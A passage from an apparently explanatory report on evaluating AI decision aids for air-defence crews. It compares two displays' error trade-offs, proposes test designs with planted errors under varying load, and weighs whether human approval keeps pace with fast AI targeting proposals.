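| Wrong proposals rejected, out of 10 | 3 | 8 |
| All decisions correct | 98.3% | 96.8% |
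| Wrong shots | 7 | 2 |

Display A has the better overall score, although it leads to more than three times as many wrong shots as display B. Display B prevents five of those wrong shots, but its users also refuse 20 more shots at real attackers. If a refused shot is lost, B is better only when a wrong shot is more than four times as bad as a missed one. If the crew can reconsider 20 seconds later, B is better under a much wider range of assumptions about how much worse a wrong shot is.

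Experimenters should also report how long decisions took. They should count decisions that came too late as a separate outcome, because an average would hide the few that did. They should also run the same cases with the software alone and with crews who see the tracks but no proposals. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a good result for crew and software together came entirely from the software. Half the crews should start with the aid and half without it.

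Airport security software already plants errors in routine work by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real luggage and notifying the screener afterwards. Copying this on an operational air-defence console would be dangerous, because a crew that knew about the false attacks might dismiss a real one. Using a simulator, or an exercise with the launchers disconnected, would be safer.

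### Whether people can keep up

Critics doubt that a person's approval means much when the software works this fast. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI helps to make. The DASH figures give this worry some support, because software can propose ten options in eight seconds and no one can check them all for subtle errors in that time.

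The developers reply that the software gives people more time to think. According to Henley, the military programmers in MASH wanted the machine to process most of the data while the operator kept control of the final tactical decision. Elizabeth Frost, who led the Air Force Research Laboratory's part of the later DASH, said a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's mental resources. Claude also expected people would have to check the options for the foreseeable future.

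Both sides could be right, depending on how crews use the time they save. If software cuts planning time from 19 minutes to one and the crew still handles one problem, it has 18 minutes left for checking. But the captain in MASH described completing five or six taskings in the time that one used to take, which leaves about ten minutes for each, including preparation. Commanders who measure success by the number of taskings will push crews to use the saved time for more taskings.

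In air defence, the enemy decides how many tracks arrive at once. A faster aid could help a crew with three tracks examine each one properly, but could lead a crew with 30 to approve proposals as quickly as they appear. A test should therefore repeat the planted errors at several levels of load to find the level at which the crew stops rejecting them.
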